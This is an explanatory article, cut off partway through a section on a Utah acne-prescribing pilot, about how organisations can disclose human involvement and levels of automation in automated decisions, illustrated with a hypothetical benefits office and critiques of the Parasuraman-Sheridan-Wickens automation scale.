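# Transparency about human involvement and levels of automation in automated decisions

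## Automated decisions and the people involved in them

Automated decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions about people, wholly or partly. Banks use it to approve or decline loans, employers to choose whom to interview, hospitals to help with diagnoses and welfare agencies to decide who qualifies for support. The program may apply a few fixed rules, or it may be a machine-learning model, which derives its own rules from past cases. A member of staff may check the result, but the person affected often cannot tell whether anyone did. *Transparency and Accountability*, a chapter in a textbook on building machine-learning systems, gives loans, policing and criminal sentencing as areas where people may not see how much of a decision came from humans, hand-written rules or a learned model.

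The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's privacy regulator, reports in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when automated decision-making that could affect them uses their personal information. However, it is easy to say yes to a survey question like that, and the figure doesn't show whether people could do anything with the knowledge. That depends a good deal on what an organisation tells them.

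### One application, three offices

A hypothetical city benefits office receives 10,000 applications for help with rent each year, and its software refuses 1,000 of them. One of the refused applicants is a cleaner whose employer fell behind on wages and then paid two months at once.

The software begins by collecting data: the application form, and the cleaner's earnings as the tax authority recorded them. It then computes a score between 0 and 100 for how well the records support the claim. The double payment does not match the income on the form, so the score comes out at 24. A fixed rule turns any score below 30 into a refusal, and the software prints and posts a letter. A person could do any of these four jobs instead, and in many offices a person still does some of them. (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens built their model of automation, published in 2000, on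 much the same four steps, with a ten-level scale for how far a machine has taken over.)

The cleaner reads two sentences: the office has assessed the application and decided to refuse it, and anyone who disagrees may write back within 30 days.

Now suppose the software decides alone and nobody at the office ever looks at a refusal. When the cleaner writes back, a clerk types any new figures into the form and the software runs again.

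Suppose an officer has to approve each of 1,000 refusals a year before the letter goes out. This takes about 167 hours a year at ten minutes a file, or under 17 at one minute.

Or suppose an officer opens a file only when someone appeals. If 50 of the 1,000 refused applicants appeal, the other 950 refusals stand without any human having looked at them.

The cleaner gets the same letter in all three cases, and both sentences are true in all three. The sensible reply differs in each case, but nothing in the letter shows which one applies. If no officer looks at the file until there is an appeal, appealing with a payslip and a short note might settle the matter. If an officer has already approved the refusal, the cleaner would do better to ask what that officer saw and then send something new. If the software decides alone, explaining the late wages won't help, because only a changed figure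 can change the score. If the form has no box for late wages, the cleaner has to go to an ombudsman or a court.

In practice, offices often mix automation with human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes one common arrangement in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where staff check a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. If the city's officers sampled 100 of the 1,000 refusals, each refused applicant would have a one-in-ten chance of a human review without asking for it, and would not know whether it had happened. The EDPS warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

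### What counts as automated

Under some official usage, the office with an approving officer would not count as making automated decisions, since the software advises and the officer decides. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reserves the term for solely automated decisions with significant effects in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). "Solely automated" is a legal term for a decision without meaningful human involvement.

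The EDPS lists this reasoning as a flawed assumption about human oversight. By the time the officer opens the cleaner's file, the software has already picked out which records matter, compared them and put a 24 next to the name. If the officer accepts the 24 because a computer produced it, the outcome is the same as if the software had decided alone. The researcher Ben Wagner has called this "quasi-automation". The EDPS classes advisory tools as only partially automated, but says that where staff rely heavily on them, an organisation should treat them as if they ran on their own.

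The wide sense seems better for deciding what people should be told about a decision, because the cleaner is uninformed whether or not an officer clicked "approve". The definition should also cover a wide range of technology. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision-making*, counts any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision process, from one that calculates a payment using a statutory formula to one that uses machine learning. Even crude programs can do serious harm. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, compared tax records with the income people had declared. A similar comparison went wrong in the cleaner's case.

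A wide definition covers a lot of ordinary software. The OAIC accepts that even word-processing tools are computer programs, though people don't need to be told that an officer used one to type a letter. Australian law narrows the category to programs that make the decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, which can include recommending an outcome to a human. It is not obvious which programs meet this test. The OAIC asked the public about this and suggested some factors to consider, which DECA (2026), an Australian industry body, reprinted in its reply. They include how far people rely on the output, whether the output is advisory or settles the matter, and the "ability and likelihood" of a human override, meaning that a person replaces the suggested outcome with another. Likelihood matters separately from ability because an officer may have the power to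 reverse any refusal but never do so in practice.

### The applicant, the officer and the city

The cleaner is the affected person, the person the decision is about. The officer is the reviewer, someone inside the deciding organisation who can approve, adjust or override what the software suggests. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, would call the officer an operator. The city is the deploying organisation because it runs the system under its own authority, even if it bought the software from a vendor.

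Only the city can be sure which of the three arrangements it uses, and it has its own reasons to disclose this or not. *Transparency you can trust* (2019), by Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, adapts Adrian Weller's list of what different parties want from transparency. People affected by a decision want to check that the system worked properly and to be able to challenge the decision meaningfully. A deployer may want them to feel comfortable enough to keep using the system. A city with one officer to hear 50 appeals a year has little reason to write letters that would prompt 500.

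The cleaner and the officer can both gain human agency from disclosure, meaning the ability to understand a decision, choose a response and have that response make a difference. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) analyse agency by considering the information a person has, the choices open to that person, and the rules and mandate under which the person works. Agency is the room for responsible action that these factors leave, and a shortage of any of them reduces it.

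Brännström and colleagues applied this to a recruitment tool that a municipality was thinking of adopting. The vendor insisted that the tool only supported recruiters, who would make the decisions themselves. Recruiters could see a ranked list of candidates and open each one down to single interview answers, but they could not edit a score. Accepting the ranking took no effort, while departing from it meant working around the tool, possibly for hundreds of applicants. Brännström and colleagues judged that this imbalance invites automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They assessed the tool before the municipality deployed it, so they inferred this from the design and did not measure what recruiters did. The benefits officer could be in the same position, with one button for approving a refusal and a two-page memo for reversing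 it.

Brännström and colleagues designed the model for the person who uses the software, but it also fits the applicant. For the cleaner, the information is the letter, and the choices are to send a payslip, appeal, complain, sue or give up. The rules set the deadline and determine who may reverse the refusal. A frank letter is little help to the cleaner if nobody has the power to reverse the refusal. A generous right of appeal may also go unused if applicants assume that an officer has already reviewed the file.

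Felzmann and colleagues, discussing EU data protection law, point out that much of the legal thinking about transparency is built around a person who weighs information and then consents or declines. This describes a shopper better than a benefits applicant. The applicant cannot take the claim to a rival benefits office, so any agency they have must lie mostly in what they can do after a refusal.

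People who do not know what produced an outcome tend to guess and then act on the guess. *Transparency and Accountability* describes a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62% of participating Facebook users did not know that software selected the posts they saw. Participants often thought that friends whose posts were missing had chosen to exclude them. A news feed matters less than the rent, but the cleaner could easily make the same kind of mistake, attributing software's decision to an unsympathetic officer and writing a letter to plead with that officer.

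### Explaining an output and disclosing the human role

Suppose the city explains the output in its letter by adding that the tax record for March shows higher earnings than the cleaner declared. The EDPS separates local explanations, which cover a single decision, from global ones, which describe how a system generally weighs factors such as income. Felzmann and colleagues similarly distinguish telling people beforehand how a system reaches decisions from tracing afterwards how it reached a particular one. An organisation could provide all of these explanations without mentioning any human involvement. The cleaner would now know what to dispute, but not whether anyone had looked at the file or could change the result.

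The recruitment tool gave recruiters more explanation than most systems do, showing them every question, answer and score, but it did not show which scores came from AI models and which came from human assessors to whom the vendor had outsourced the work. This mattered because the models and the assessors worked differently. A model scored each answer separately, after a translation step that removed some traces of the candidate's grammar and spelling. A human assessor read the whole interview, which provided more information to judge by but also more that could prejudice the assessor. The vendor's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used models, but its testing and risk management did not fully cover the human fallback. Recruiters who were reassured by those tests would therefore have applied results for models to some scores given by people.

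Candidates were told that AI would interview and evaluate them, but not that a human might do the scoring. People usually worry about the opposite problem, undisclosed automation. Brännström and colleagues interviewed only two people who had encountered the tool as candidates, which is thin evidence about what candidates in general believed, but the finding that candidates weren't told about possible human scoring doesn't depend on those interviews.

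Disclosing the officer's role without the reason for the decision is no better. The cleaner would not know that the March earnings were the problem if told only that "an officer approved this decision".

Somebody at the city also played a part earlier, by choosing 30 as the cut-off. With a cut-off of 20, the cleaner would not have been refused. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Diakopoulos, 2016) drew on a workshop of about 50 journalists and academics to propose what organisations might disclose about their algorithms, under five headings: human involvement, data, the model, its inferences and whether an algorithm is used at all. By human involvement, Diakopoulos chiefly meant the system's purpose, who controls it and who answers for it. This information is useful, but it would be identical for all 10,000 applicants and would not show whether anyone had opened the cleaner's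 file.

### What the city could tell the cleaner

About the human role in a decision, an organisation can disclose the degree of automation, the reviewer's role and power, and the handling of failure. True statements from the three offices might look like this:

| Arrangement | Degree of automation | Reviewer's role and power | Handling of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | Software checked your records and refused your application. | No officer has seen your file or will see it. | If you correct a figure, the same program will run again. |
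| Officer approves each refusal | Software checked your records and recommended refusal. | An officer read your file, approved the refusal and could have reversed it. | If records conflict, the officer can ask you for documents before deciding. |
| Officer looks only after an appeal | Software checked your records and refused your application. | If you appeal, an officer will read your file and can reverse the refusal. | We find most errors only when applicants appeal. |

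*Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) cites a French law under which people who receive certain administrative decisions should learn "the degree and the mode of contribution" of the algorithm. Stating the degree alone would not help the cleaner much, since the entry would be the same for an office where nobody ever looks and one where an officer looks on appeal. Describing the reviewer's role would distinguish the two, but that is also the easiest part to exaggerate, because "an officer read your file" covers both a one-minute check and a ten-minute one. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS sets out, wants institutions to make clear whether their human oversight is genuine or merely symbolic, and to publish the results of tests of how well it works.

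The EDPS illustrates how a system should handle failure with an example very close to the cleaner's. When income records conflict with declared income, a welfare system should alert a human operator and, when necessary, hand over the case instead of continuing to a refusal. The EDPS adds that people should not assume systems do this unless they were built to. An applicant who knew that the city's software did not hand over such cases would have good reason to send the payslips before being asked.

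## The Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens model

The scale behind this model comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control a remote vehicle's mechanical arms and sensors, and how the work changes as a computer takes over more of it. The popular notion at the time was that a system was either automated or not, and Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the scale as a reply.

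In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) adopted the scale and built a design method around it. The table paraphrases the scale's ten levels and applies each to the rent office.

| Level | What the computer does | In the rent office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer reads the records, decides and writes the letter. |
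| 2 | Sets out every option | Software lists a full award, a part award, a request for documents and a refusal. |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Software offers two: ask for documents, or refuse. |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends refusal. The officer decides and sends the letter. |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out if the person agrees | Software sends the refusal once the officer clicks "approve". |
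| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person stops it in time | Software sends the refusal at 5 p.m. unless an officer blocks it. |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Software sends the refusal and notifies an officer. |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Software sends the refusal. An officer who looks up the case can see it. |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for a report | Software sends the refusal and alerts an officer only if the applicant is over 80. |
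| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Software sends the refusal and no officer hears of it. |

The wording varies slightly between versions. At level 2 of the 2000 version, the computer offers the person options, whereas in a revised version on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, the person asks for them. An officer who has to ask can read the file and form a view first, so the change could affect how independent the officer's judgment is.

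### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting. A computer may already have done a lot of work before then, as it had in the cleaner's case. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a job into four stages and let each have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The first stage is acquiring information. In air traffic control, one of the paper's main examples, a computer can sort aircraft by priority or highlight some of them while the controller still sees the rest. It can also filter them, which is a higher level of automation because some information never reaches the controller. The second stage is analysing the information. A fairly simple program projects an aircraft's path a few minutes ahead. A more advanced one combines several measurements into a single value, as the city's software does when it gives the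 cleaner a 24.

The third stage is choosing an action, and the ten levels fit this stage best. Parasuraman and colleagues compare two systems for keeping aircraft from flying into the ground. One recommends a single manoeuvre, which the pilot may ignore (level 4). The other, then proposed for combat aircraft, takes control if the pilot does not act (level 7). The fourth stage is carrying out the action. Their example is a photocopier, which can sort and staple the copies or leave that to the user.

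The office in which an officer approves each refusal is at level 5 for choosing an action, but close to fully automatic at the other three stages. Giving only the 5 would hide the fact that the officer sees only the records the software fetched. If the software never fetches payslips, an officer with full power to reverse the refusal may see no reason to do so. Slides from NASA give a similar example of a cockpit display that can show all the nearby aircraft or only the one most likely to be a threat. A pilot with the second display has the same authority over where to fly, but less information.

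### How a designer would use the model

Parasuraman and colleagues offer the model to system designers as an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. The designer first identifies which stages the automation would cover and chooses a provisional level for each. The designer then estimates how well the operator would perform at those levels, using four primary criteria: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the expected performance is poor, the designer changes the levels. The designer then applies secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of errors, and repeats the steps if these suggest a different choice.

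Suppose the city is deciding how far its software should go in choosing whom to refuse. Mental workload, the effort the job demands of the operator, is a reason to choose a fairly high level of automation. At ten minutes a file, an officer would need about 1,667 hours a year to decide all 10,000 applications by hand, which is roughly a full-time job. Checking only the 1,000 recommended refusals would take a tenth of that time. But automation can also create work, for instance if the officer has to click through several screens to find out where a 24 came from.

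Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An officer who read every application might notice within a week that a large local employer had started paying wages late, but might take months to notice if they saw only a queue of low scores.

Complacency means failing to check automation because it is usually right. If the first 98 recommendations hold up, the officer has little reason to read the 99th closely, even if it is the cleaner's. Skill loss is slower. After five years of approving recommendations, the officer may no longer be able to work out a claim from raw records, and would then be a poor safeguard even when paying full attention. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, similarly warns in a design standard that operators cannot maintain awareness passively, and that less active involvement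 may slow their responses in an emergency and eventually cause them to lose knowledge or skills.

Reliability matters because the other benefits depend on it. If the scores are often wrong, the officer has to redo the work and saves no time. How much harm an error does depends on what the system decides. A wrong refusal could leave the cleaner without a home, while a reminder letter sent by mistake only wastes the city's postage.

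These criteria often conflict. Workload tends to favour more automation, while the other three primary criteria tend to favour less, at least for choosing an action. The paper has no formula for weighing them, so two careful designers could follow the same steps and choose different levels. "Objective basis" therefore seems too strong, though designers who follow the procedure do have to think about the operator before building anything.

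Parasuraman and colleagues are more definite about high-risk decisions. For air traffic control, they recommend that a computer may acquire and analyse information at a high level of automation if it does so reliably, but should choose actions at a high level only when the risk is low. Otherwise it should go no further than suggesting one option, which is level 4. If designers go further in a risky setting, they should leave the controller some part in carrying out the action, as a last chance to catch a mistake. The main exception is when a person has no time to respond.

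By this standard, the office with the approving officer may be automated one level too far. At level 5 the officer sends a refusal with one click. At level 4 the officer would have to prepare the letter as well, which gives a reason to look at the facts again. Whether a refusal of rent support counts as high-risk is a matter of judgment. It is less final than a mid-air collision because an appeal can reverse it, at least if the appeal succeeds before the landlord evicts the tenant. But the city is under no time pressure that would justify leaving the officer out.

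### Control and information on one scale

Up to level 7, each step on the scale gives the computer a larger part in the decision. Above that, the scale measures how much the person is told. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the software makes the same decision and acts on it in the same way, and no officer can prevent it. The levels differ only in when the software informs the officer: always at level 7, on request at level 8, and when the software decides to at level 9.

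The undersea origin may explain why the scale combines control and information. An operator on a ship knows only what the vehicle on the sea floor sends up, so an operator who stops getting reports has nearly lost control. In an office, people can easily have one without the other. The city could notify officers of every refusal but give them no power to reverse any, which would be level 7. Or it could send no notices but let officers look up any case and reverse it, which would be level 8. The second arrangement ranks as more automated, even though its officers can do more for the cleaner.

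So if the cleaner learned that the city had moved from level 8 to level 7, they would know only that staff now hear about refusals more often, not whether any staff member can help.

### The affected person's place in the model

"The human" in the ten levels of automation is the operator. This works reasonably well in aviation, where the pilot is on the same aircraft as the passengers and wants the same outcome. It works less well in a benefits decision, where the officer is the operator but the cleaner claiming the benefit has to find the rent if the claim is refused.

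The scale gives odd results when the cleaner is treated as the operator. In the office where software decides alone, the cleaner receives a letter after every decision, so the system is at level 7 for the cleaner. If no officer ever hears of the refusal, the same system is at level 10 for the officer. When an officer approves each refusal, the system is at level 5 for the officer, but the cleaner still only gets a letter afterwards, as in the office that opens files only on appeal. All three systems are effectively at level 7 for the cleaner.

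The exercise also suggests an option close to level 6 that the city has not tried. The city could notify the cleaner that it intends to refuse the claim in 14 days, and accept payslips before then. A true level 6 would let the cleaner veto the refusal, which no benefits office would accept. The cleaner can already write back within 30 days, but only after the refusal has taken effect.

The scale does not cover appeals, because it ends once the computer has acted. An office where nobody can reverse a refusal can therefore have the same level as one where an officer hears every appeal with an open mind.

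The 2000 model includes affected people only under the consequences of errors, as people whom the system might harm. Passengers count there because a bad decision could kill them. The designer never has to ask what affected people know or what they can do about a decision.

The scale also does not specify who is answerable to them. David Kaber, a human factors researcher then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead paper of a journal's special issue on automation levels. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists criticisms that Kaber noted there, including that the levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". At level 5, the officer who clicked "approve", the manager who set the cut-off at 30, or the vendor might be responsible for the cleaner's refusal.

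### Whether more automation means less control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale puts human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, which leads designers to think that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman's own textbook had also presented them this way. The paper instead uses two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A camera can be high on both, because it does a great deal automatically and the photographer still feels in charge of the picture. An airbag is rightly high on automation and low on control, because nobody has time to approve its deployment. Playing the piano is low on automation and high on control, and a mousetrap is low on both.

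One reply is that the 2000 model has four stages as well as levels, so it was never a single line. Even Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, an FAA specialist's critique of how people in aviation talk about automation, describes it as two-dimensional. For example, a camera can measure light fully automatically while a person decides what to photograph. Shneiderman acknowledges the four stages but still thinks that "the underlying message is that the goal is full automation/autonomy". That is hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper's advice that designers stop at level 4 when the risk is high.

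Still, Shneiderman's point holds within a single stage. Two offices may both be at level 5, but in one the officer can only click "approve" or "reject", while in the other the officer can also correct a figure, watch the score change and award part of the claim. The second officer has far more control, although the software does no less work. The recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied was closer to the first office's, since recruiters could not edit the scores.

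People who build and run complex systems have also had trouble with levels of automation. *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2017) quotes an aviation report on airlines that began with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations do not fall into a single order from low to high automation. After some experience, several of the airlines dropped the definitions and revised their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

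Kaliardos reports that the FAA does not use levels when it approves aircraft designs. Its specialists may go through hundreds of functions, and a level would hide the details they need. For cars, Kaliardos counts three functions: controlling speed, steering and reacting to obstacles. Each has a normal and a fallback mode, may or may not include judging the conditions, and involves both deciding and acting. That makes 24 possibilities, which the car industry's standard reduces to six levels.

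An anecdote from oil drilling supports the same conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop where a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence, but the industry group behind the question had spent five or six meetings on the idea, so it had at least considered the levels seriously.

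Sheridan has replied to some of this criticism. In a remark from 2000 that Shneiderman quotes, he was surprised that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the original report was never intended to guide system design. This seems a fair defence of the 1978 scale but a weak one of the 2000 paper, which Sheridan co-wrote and which does offer such guidance.

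### Whether the work can be divided

The idea of dividing work between people and machines is older than the scale. In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. It credited people with improvising and exercising judgment, and machines with responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that methods of this kind cannot bring progress. Such methods rest on the assumption that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else, but in practice automation changes the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and machines can get along together.

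Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues develop this into a method called coactive design, which starts from how a person and a machine depend on each other during a task. The designer then asks what each needs to observe about the other, what each needs to be able to predict, and how each can direct the other. In the rent office, the officer needs to see which records produced the 24, and the software needs a fact that only a person is likely to have, that the employer paid two months' wages at once. Both contribute to analysing the cleaner's income, and assigning the analysis stage a level would not show what information each needs from the other.

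Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote in their 2000 abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new demands for coordination. In 2008 they replied to Dekker and Woods and to a later paper by Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. They called the "abracadabra" label a caricature and pointed to several factual and conceptual errors in their critics' description of the model.

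Both sides accept that automation changes people's work, but they dispute whether stages and levels help a designer see how. In the cleaner's case, the stages show that the software chose the records before the officer saw anything. But they cannot easily describe an officer who adds a note about the late wages, has the software recalculate and then asks for one more document.

The critics of levels also disagree with each other. Shneiderman shares the dislike of levels but rejects Johnson's picture of people and computers as co-active partners, because he sees computers as tools that should support human work and thinks designers should make human responsibility clear. Shneiderman's framing has an advantage for affected people, because the cleaner can hold the city to account but can do little after being told only that an officer and a program decided as a team. Johnson's questions about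 what each side can observe and direct are still useful to a designer who doesn't call the software a partner.

### Whether the levels predict performance

To use the design method, the city would have to predict how its officers would perform at levels 4 and 5 before choosing between them. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a warning from 1985 that they think has held up: methods for dividing work between people and machines depend on large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to each new design, and such data "probably never will" exist.

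Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel go further and doubt that the criteria measure anything. In their 2002 and 2004 papers, they called situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation "folk models", everyday notions without a strong empirical basis. If they were right, designers could not meaningfully test a level of automation against the primary criteria. Parasuraman and colleagues devote most of their 2008 reply to this charge. They point to a large body of experiments and explain that researchers can measure all three concepts through behaviour, physiological signals and self-ratings, supplemented by computational models. They also argue that claims about these concepts can be proved false.

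That reply makes it reasonable to use the concepts, but it leaves open whether a higher level of automation changes them predictably, particularly for experts doing complicated work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent about twenty years on realistic simulator studies of complex process control, say that it mostly does not. They reexamined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which had found that more automation improves routine performance, and noticed that only four used participants other than students. They then added their own study, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator.

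For each study they give a rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance on the main task. A value of 1 means that performance rose consistently with automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that there was no such relation. The correlation was 1 for airline pilots and −0.816 for military personnel working outside their specialty. It was 0 for air traffic controllers, for a group of active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios, and for the nuclear operators. In the nuclear study, situation awareness rose consistently with automation (a correlation of 1), although the usual worry is that it declines.

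These five numbers are not robust, because the ranking method treats two levels as equal when the difference between them is not statistically significant. A 0 may mean only that the experiment was too small to detect an effect, a common problem when participants are scarce experts. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the method. The numbers show that findings from students don't automatically apply to experts, but not that the levels make no difference to experts.

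Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to Kaber, who had conceded much of the case against the levels but still wanted to keep them. By their account, Kaber's reasons were that the levels are handy and that researchers have nothing better to give designers. Kaber proposed a more detailed set of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it, and that more detail won't help if the underlying concepts are wrong. They accept that the levels may be useful for the kind of simple work that students can learn in a few hours.

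Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to Kaber by defending a trade-off model that combines stages and levels into one overall degree of automation. In this model, more automation brings larger benefits while it works and larger problems when it fails. Wickens argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns. The NASA slides present the same trade-off and add that transparency can reduce the problems by supporting the operator's situation awareness. Transparency there means what the operator can see, so this is a reason to show the officer how the 24 came about, regardless of what the city writes to the cleaner.

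None of these studies tested the review of benefit claims, which falls somewhere between a student experiment and running a nuclear plant. For an office like the city's, the advice to stop at level 4 for risky decisions therefore rests more on sensible judgment than on data about benefits officers. The city can still use the stages and levels to describe its system, since telling the cleaner that software fetched the records and an officer approved the refusal requires no prediction. If it also wants to say that the officer's approval makes wrong refusals less likely, it will have to check that in its own files.

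## Describing the degree of automation

An organisation can describe how automated its decisions are in one word or in several pages. The least detailed description is a yes-or-no label, such as "we use automated decision-making". A choice of three categories (fully, partly or not automated) gives slightly more information, and a single level on a scale gives more again. A profile is still more detailed because it gives one level for each stage of the work.

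### Four descriptions of the rent office

The answer to a yes-or-no question about whether a decision is automated depends on whether advisory software counts as automation. If it doesn't, an office that uses such software but has an officer approve the decision can answer no.

Three categories separate that office (partly automated) from the one where software decides alone (fully automated). It is less clear where to put the office that opens files only on appeal. Its software makes every refusal, so "fully" seems right, but a manager could point to the 50 appeals a year and choose "partly". The same word would also fit an office where officers decide everything and software only looks up the tax record. (Australian law has just two categories, and they leave similar room for judgment.)

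On the ten-level scale, the approving office is at level 5. The office where software decides alone is at level 10 if no officer hears of the refusals, and the appeals office is at level 8 if officers can look up any case. The three offices have different levels, but few applicants would know what level 8 means. They might also take it to mean 80% automated, but the scale only ranks arrangements.

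A profile for the three offices might look like this:

| Stage | Software decides alone | Officer approves each refusal | Officer looks only after an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fully automatic | Fully automatic | Fully automatic at first. On appeal, the officer can ask for payslips. |
| Analysing it | Fully automatic | Fully automatic. The officer sees the score. | Fully automatic at first. On appeal, the officer works out the income again. |
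| Choosing an action | Level 10 | Level 5 | Level 8 at first. On appeal, the officer decides. |
| Carrying it out | Fully automatic | Software posts the letter after the officer's click. | Fully automatic at first. On appeal, the officer writes the letter. |

The approving office looks better for the cleaner than the appeals office when each is described by a single level of automation. The profile makes this less obvious, because it shows that the approving officer can reverse a refusal but works only from what the software fetched, whereas the appeals officer can look at new evidence. An applicant with many payslips to show might well prefer the appeals office, as long as they know they have to appeal.

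A profile is too long for most letters and suits an ombudsman or an auditor better than an applicant. It can also be too coarse. Brännström and colleagues instead described their recruitment tool with a diagram. It shows each piece of information, such as a candidate's answer or a score, each step that turns one piece into another, and the person or role responsible for each step. In the rent office, one arrow would run from the form and the tax record to the 24, and another from the 24 to the refusal.

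The diagram showed that candidates chatted with a program that only recorded their answers, while separate models did the scoring. A level of automation would not have shown this, and the candidates interviewed had not realised it. Brännström and colleagues think that giving candidates the diagram, or the same information in another form, would reduce such misunderstandings. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

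### Several routes through one system

All these descriptions work best when every case takes the same path. The recruitment tool mixed fixed rules, models and human assessors, so no single level of automation fits all its candidates.

The rent office could have the same problem. Suppose its software grants 9,000 applications without involving anyone, while an officer approves each of the 1,000 refusals. The city could truthfully report that it fully automates 90% of its decisions, but it would be much more useful to tell the cleaner that an officer approves every refusal. Another city that sent a random tenth of its files to an officer could report the same 90%, even though nobody would have looked at most of the applications it refused.

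A statement about the system can also be true but misleading about a particular case. In the appeals office, "officers review our decisions" is true of only 50 of the 1,000 refusals. The city could avoid this by describing the individual decision: "No officer has looked at your application. One will if you appeal." This need not take much work, since the software that prints the letter could also check whether anyone has opened the file.

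### Labels on individual decisions: the EU database

Online platforms in the European Union already label huge numbers of individual decisions by their degree of automation. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons, including any use of automation. It also sends a version without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. One yes-or-no field records whether software detected the content, and another records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Together, the two fields form a short profile of how automation was used in detection and decision-making.

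*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million of these statements from a two-month period. Platforms reported using automation both to detect and to decide on most of the content they restricted, except X (formerly Twitter), which reported no automation. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, so the platforms were probably not counting the same things.

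Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, compared all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies. A "not automated" entry from X in those months is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, partly attribute such problems to the database's structure, which leaves a lot to the platforms' discretion.

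These figures come from the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since. But even a careful platform would find it hard to apply "partially automated" consistently. If a moderator spends four seconds on each post in a queue that software put together, one company might call the decision partially automated and another not automated, and a user who wants to complain would learn little from either label.

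One big advantage of fixed categories is that researchers can count how often each is used. Researchers could see the inconsistencies because every platform had to choose from the same few options.

### Free text about a tool: the UK standard

The British government relies more on free text. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a template that public bodies fill in and publish for the algorithmic tools they use. It has a short first part for general readers and a longer second part with the details. In the fields about the human role, public bodies describe how the tool fits into the wider process, what information it gives staff, which decisions people make or review, what training those people need, and how members of the public can appeal.

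The rent office could write its profile in ordinary sentences, saying that its software recommends refusals, that an officer sees the score, the form and the tax record, and that the officer must approve each refusal before the letter goes out. An applicant who read this carefully could work out that officers don't see payslips unless somebody sends them.

However, the city could answer all of these questions truthfully without stating how many minutes an officer spends on a file or how often officers reverse refusals. Free text is also harder to compare, so nobody could check thousands of such records against each other as Trujillo and colleagues did. Because each record describes a tool, the cleaner would still have to work out which route their own application took. They also probably won't know the record exists unless the letter mentions it.

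### When the level changes: the Utah acne pilot

A description can be accurate when an organisation publishes it and wrong a month later. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) described the software as working under physician oversight, while the headline *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) suggests the opposite. Each is a fair description of part of the pilot.

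The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app analyses the images, scores the acne's severity and, if appropriate, prescribes a treatment. It can only choose a treatment that the company approved beforehand, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients with severe acne go to a human doctor instead.

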